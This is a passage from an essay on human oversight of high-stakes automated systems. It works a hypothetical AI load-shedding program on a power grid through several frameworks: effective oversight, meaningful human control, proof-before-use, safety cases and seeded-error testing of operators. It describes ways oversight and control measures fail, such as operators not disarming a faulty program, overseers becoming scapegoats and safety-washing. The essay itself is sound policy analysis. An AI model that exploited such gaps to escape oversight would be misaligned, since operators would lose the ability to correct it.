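| Who decides | The manufacturer sets the domain and risk criteria, an approval authority checks them, and member states control road use | EASA | The manufacturer sets the purpose, a notified body or regulator checks it, and hospitals choose how to use the device |
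| What is limited | Use, place, conditions and numbers | Human role and severity of failure | Task, patients and type of result |
| Evidence | Scenario tests, audits and reports from the road | Learning assurance and a safety assessment | Accuracy studies and some randomised trials |
| Fallback | The vehicle stops in a safe place | The crew overrides, or conventional equipment takes over | A clinician reads the case |

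Almost everywhere, the first step is to narrow the domain in which a system may operate, mainly because this makes its safety more practical to prove. A tester can list most of what might happen in a car park at 30 km/h, but not what might happen on every road in Europe. Unexpected events can still occur in a narrow domain, as when traffic lights went dark in San Francisco.

How much autonomy the evidence can justify depends on whether failures are common enough to measure. Road injuries and missed cancers are common enough that Waymo and the MASAI trial could measure them within a few years. Crashes caused by a single airliner component are far too rare for that, so EASA keeps learned components out of the functions where a failure would be worst and keeps a person in charge of the rest.

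Keeping a person responsible does the least to make a system safe. It gives that person a reason to be careful, but a pilot who is accountable for a Level 2 system still needs time and information to override it. Regulators can instead make the manufacturer responsible, as driverless vehicles and IDx-DR show. This is fairer when nobody else could have prevented the error.

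## Proposed tests for how much autonomy is acceptable

Researchers have also proposed tests that could apply to any high-stakes system. They differ mainly in whether people must be able to correct each harmful action, shape the rules behind it, or justify using the system at all.

A hard case for these tests is a program that disconnects customers from a power grid. European grids run at 50 Hz. If a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid can collapse. To prevent this, grid companies automatically cut off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. In a simplified model, the frequency at first falls each second by:

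50 × D/(2H)

D is the missing share of the supply. H is how many seconds the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines could replace the grid's full output. If 20% of the supply is missing and H is 4 seconds, the frequency falls by 1.25 Hz a second. If other power stations disconnect at 47.5 Hz, the company has two seconds to act.

Conventional relays cut off fixed groups of customers when the grid's frequency reaches fixed levels. Suppose a company adds an AI program that decides within milliseconds how many customers to disconnect and where, so that fewer people lose power. The relays remain as a fallback. As in the grid example from the discussion of the AI Act, an operator can step in only afterwards, by reconnecting customers or disarming the program.

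### Whether a person can reduce the risk

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They consider an overseer effective only if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
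- **Self-control:** she can choose an action and carry it out, which boredom or exhaustion may prevent.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

An overseer whose stop button doesn't work has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". An overseer with a working button, full information and a clear head can still be ineffective, or even harmful, if she wants the wrong thing. Their example is a racist who oversees university admissions and overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

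The grid operator has no causal power over the program's choice in a single disconnection, and more training or a better display wouldn't change that. She does have causal power over repeated mistakes and over how long customers stay without electricity. Whether her oversight is effective therefore depends on the risk, which a company obscures if it says only that she is "overseeing the program".

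The operator's intentions matter too. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after each override may avoid overriding a system even when they should. The grid company could reduce this problem by also requiring operators to explain why they left the program armed after a warning.

Gaube and colleagues turn these conditions into a practical framework. For monitoring, they check whether the overseer has the relevant information, can notice it and interprets it correctly. For intervention, they check whether she can act and whether the action is feasible at that moment. They also divide oversight into layers. The grid operator works in the real-time layer, engineers who study months of data and retrain the program work in the systemic layer, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

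Adding layers can create new problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other.

They offer less guidance when real-time oversight is infeasible. They suggest that developers of systems made of several interacting AI models might need to set guardrails before deployment, but they leave open what regulators or designers should do where meaningful oversight isn't achievable. On the grid, a guardrail could be a cap on the number of customers the program may disconnect at once, which would work in milliseconds. But neither framework settles whether the company may use the program with only that protection. Sterz and colleagues explicitly leave open how effective oversight must be in a given context.

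### Meaningful human control

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person's presence isn't enough for such control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on has no meaningful control over what follows.

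Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza. Under that theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have accepted as their own. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because they chose that method.

Meaningful human control over a machine has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system, including the people who operate it, responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Tracing means that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who designs or interacts with it and properly understands it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) specifies that this understanding must be both moral and technical.

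Tracking depends on what would have happened if the reasons had been different. The grid company can test this in a simulator by adding a dialysis clinic to a district that the program disconnected during a recorded power shortage, then replaying the shortage. If the program still disconnects that district when disconnecting another would have worked equally well, it isn't tracking a reason that almost everyone would accept.

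According to *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, meaningful human control depends mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons, and less on their direct causal influence. A program that acts in milliseconds can therefore pass this test without an operator intervening, even though nobody can effectively oversee its individual actions.

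Tracking is harder to establish when the reasons are broader. Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the immediate action, from distal ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car might brake correctly for every pedestrian and still fail to respond to its driver's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The grid program might balance supply and demand perfectly while always disconnecting the same poor district, because demand there is easiest to predict. Each disconnection would look reasonable on its own, so someone would have to compare many of them to notice the pattern.

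The program can stop meeting the tracing condition even if it never changes. This would happen, for example, if the only engineer who understood its limits left the supplier and nobody at the grid company knew which kinds of shortage were missing from the training data.

The main difficulty is deciding whose reasons count. A hospital, a factory and a household would rank the grid's customers differently, and the two conditions don't settle whose ranking to use. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a literature review, also found no consistent view among researchers of which conditions are essential to the concept, although tracing appeared 17 times in its sample and tracking 12 times.

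Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that, in practice, people may have to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system responds to relevant facts, but they don't supply one. If a company sets that threshold too low, a system could meet both conditions and still fail too often to be worth using.

### Proof before use

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) proposes requiring institutions to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. The paper examines 41 policies, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular programs.

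Green objects partly because people usually can't do what these policies expect, which fits much of the evidence on reviewers' accuracy. The policies can also make it easier for a government to adopt a bad algorithm, because the presence of a person reassures the public.

Green cites as an example a 2016 judgment in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that assesses defendants' risk, when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it can't change any sentences, and that if it can, the judge's discretion doesn't remove the court's own doubts about its accuracy and fairness.

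Green proposes that an agency first justify the algorithm in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the role of the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is, given the stakes, and how much discretion the decision needs:

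| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm involved only where research shows a benefit |

Deciding how much load to shed is mostly calculation and requires little discretion. Choosing who loses power first requires a great deal, but people can make that choice in advance by ranking hospitals, waterworks and other customers. The program should therefore make the immediate decision if tests show that it is trustworthy. Green warns that too much human involvement in such cases could make decisions worse.

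The table is less helpful if the program turns out to be untrustworthy, because people can't make the decision in two seconds either. But Green notes that an agency can reject an algorithm and still look for other improvements. The grid company could keep its relays and adjust the groups of customers the relays disconnect.

Green wants developers to test oversight with laypeople first, because such experiments are quick and can reveal basic problems. Practitioners would then use the algorithm in a laboratory, and an agency that adopted it would keep monitoring their performance. Until there is evidence that oversight works, the agency should assume it doesn't. This assumption is the most valuable part of the proposal, since a company would otherwise have little reason to look for evidence that its overseers are ineffective.

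Public approval is harder to apply to a power grid than to the government decisions Green was writing about, such as sentencing and welfare. A public vote on every update to grid software would be slow, and publishing every detail could help an attacker. A reasonable compromise would be for an elected body to approve the priority list and the acceptable risk, while independent engineers check the program.

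### A safety case for the oversight that exists

Developers of other systems could also write a safety case like those in the UN rules for automated driving. They would have to identify each risk and show that the available measures make it acceptable for a particular use. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) suggests using such a case to show that an AI system is sufficiently supervised, which would take more than saying that there is a human in the loop.

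They distinguish control from oversight. Control operates before or during the system's actions and aims to prevent failures, through either programmed limits or a person's intervention. Oversight involves management and governance, or takes place after the system acts, and often aims to detect failures, repair the damage or encourage better behaviour in future. The AI Act uses "oversight" more broadly, since under Article 14 a person who presses a stop button is exercising oversight.

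The distinction is useful because oversight can't prevent harm without some means of control. Some controls need no human intervention. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a car's fuel injection, which is too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. Preset limits are enough only if engineers can fully specify the system and the situations in which the limits must apply. The grid's relays nearly meet that condition, but an AI program that learned from data probably doesn't, which is a good reason to put simple limits around it.

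Some arrangements fit either category. A quality inspector at the end of an automated production line controls the output if she counts as part of the system, and oversees it if she doesn't. Manheim and Homewood recommend documenting what each measure does and how it can fail, whichever label the company chooses. For the grid program, this could give:

| Measure | When it takes effect | Risk it addresses | How it can fail |
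|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on disconnections | Immediately | The program cuts off far too many customers | The cap is too low for a real emergency |
| Relays | Within the two seconds | The program does nothing | They rely on the same faulty sensor |
| Operator disarms the program | Minutes after a wrong disconnection | The program repeats its mistake | She doesn't notice, or hesitates |
| Engineers review each event | Days later | Hidden faults and unfair patterns | The logs leave out important data |

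The company can then estimate whether the measures are enough. Suppose a serious shortage happens once a year, and a grid collapse would cause 10 million customer-hours of outage. The relays alone prevent a collapse 98% of the time by disconnecting 400,000 customers for an hour. With the program, the company prevents a collapse 99% of the time and disconnects only 200,000 customers for an hour. The expected loss is 592,000 customer-hours a year with the relays alone and 298,000 with the program.

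However, once every two years a sensor fault makes the program disconnect 200,000 customers for an hour when nothing is wrong. If nobody can disarm the program, each fault causes five of these disconnections before the next inspection. They add 500,000 customer-hours a year, and the total of 798,000 is worse than with the relays alone.

If operators disarm the program after its first mistake 90% of the time, the average number of mistakes per fault falls from 5 to 1.4. The total is then 438,000, which is better than with the relays alone. Operators can't prevent the first mistake, but the program is the better choice only if they disarm it after that mistake at least 52% of the time.

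This calculation uses the relays as the standard of acceptable risk, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. An hour without power is an inconvenience for most households but could kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

The company also wants its own argument to succeed. Manheim and Homewood therefore call for public documentation or external review, because they think such claims can't otherwise be distinguished from "safety-washing". They add that a change in use can invalidate the argument. For example, a safety case that relies on a passenger being able to take over a self-driving car no longer holds when the car carries only children. The grid company would similarly have to redo its calculation if wind and solar power replaced so many conventional power stations that H fell from 4 seconds to 2, because the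 same shortage would then leave one second to act.

### Testing compliance, from checklists to seeded errors

The company needs evidence that its operators reach the 52% in its safety case. A checklist can't provide that evidence, because an operator with a stop button and adequate training may still not press the button in time.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear. Dividing the work by subject would also make sense. An auditor can check by inspection that a stop button exists and disconnects the program, but has to watch people at work to find out whether they use it in time.

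For the grid, testers could replay recorded events in a control-room simulator and insert sensor faults at times the operators can't predict. They would record how often operators disarm the program before its second mistake, and how often they disarm it when nothing is wrong. Unnecessary disarming does fairly little harm here because the relays take over, so the company could tell its operators to disarm the program whenever they are in doubt.

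If the operators disarm the program in time in 45 of 50 tests with seeded faults, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 78% to 97%. This result would support a safety case that needs a rate of 52%, even if the operators were somewhat more alert than on an ordinary night, but not one that needs 85%.

The company should set the required rate before the test, as Article 9 requires of providers. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend its choice afterwards as the best possible.

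Testers can assess the engineers' later review more simply, by multiplying three figures that Manheim and Homewood suggest, which are the share of cases reviewed, the share of failures detected and the share of those then remedied. If the engineers review 80% of disconnections, recognise 90% of the wrong ones and fix the cause of half of those, they remedy only 36% of the failures. The company would gain most by improving its repairs, since even perfect detection would raise the figure only to 40%.

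Some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once. Before testing for fairness, the grid company would have to choose between giving every district the same number of hours without power and sparing districts with many elderly residents.

### Keeping a person when accuracy falls

So far, the tests have mostly judged oversight by whether it reduces harm. There are also arguments for keeping a person involved even if the number of errors goes up. Green sets out several of them while remaining sceptical that oversight policies achieve what they promise:

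- People may find it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm, so human judgement can be a matter of dignity.
- An official can respond to circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Public agencies owe part of their legitimacy to this flexibility.
- People who are affected by a decision should be told about it and be able to challenge it. An automated decision may give them no practical way to do so.

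Suppose a welfare office's program wrongly refuses 20 of 1,000 applicants, and the number rises to 24 when an official reviews every case. Four more people lose money they are entitled to, but all 1,000 get a decision from someone who could have considered their circumstances. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the review is worthwhile, but they would probably agree that it isn't if the official spends ten seconds on each case.

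The office could instead protect the right to challenge a decision by letting the program decide and allowing refused applicants to appeal to an official who can reverse the refusal. This avoids most of the errors that come from reviewing everyone. It works less well for people who are too ill or intimidated to appeal, and it doesn't work at all when the harm is irreversible.

For the power grid, these arguments support involving the public in setting the priority list and giving residents a right to find out why their district keeps losing power and to object. They don't support requiring human approval of each disconnection, because nobody expects an official to consider their street individually while the grid is about to collapse.

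The argument from responsibility is that if a program causes harm and no person made the decision, it may be unclear who can fairly be held responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Assigning an operator to the program seems to close the gap, because there is always someone to name as responsible.

But naming someone as responsible doesn't make her morally responsible. According to Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are three of their four conditions for effective oversight. The grid operator has no causal power over a disconnection that takes milliseconds, so she isn't morally responsible for it, even if it is part of her job description.

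Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral crumple zones* (2019) that such a person may only absorb the blame. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Gaube and colleagues cite Elish when they warn that overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

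Green describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated more carefully, but Green is right that the people who chose to use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

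Elish's objection is strongest when the overseer is there mainly so that somebody is accountable, and weaker when she has the information and authority to act. An operator who has both deserves some of the blame if she watches the grid program make the same mistake for an hour without disarming it.

One reply is to assign responsibility earlier, to whoever sets an AI agent's rules. Baum and colleagues argue that this person should be answerable for what the agent does, even without being at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. Being answerable here means owing others an explanation, not deserving punishment. Their argument concerns AI agents, but it also fits the grid program, where a manager approved the cap and the priority list months before the shortage. The argument doesn't fully answer Elish, since the manager could also become a scapegoat if her superiors gave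 her no real power to refuse.

Green's written justification would help with this because it would show who decided to use the system and on what evidence. After a failure, the debate could then start with that decision instead of what the operator did in the last few seconds before the failure.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, focuses on the institutions around the overseer in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024). Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies assume much the same of officials, and limit the damage by dividing their power and requiring them to explain themselves. The grid company could apply this idea by having outside engineers take turns checking a sample of the operators' decisions, and by publishing its reasons whenever it keeps the program armed after a fault.

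These arrangements would protect the public from a careless operator. They would also protect a careful operator from unfair blame, because there would be a record of what she could see and do at the time. But they can't give her more than two seconds, so the company would still need the cap and the relays to limit the damage during the emergency.
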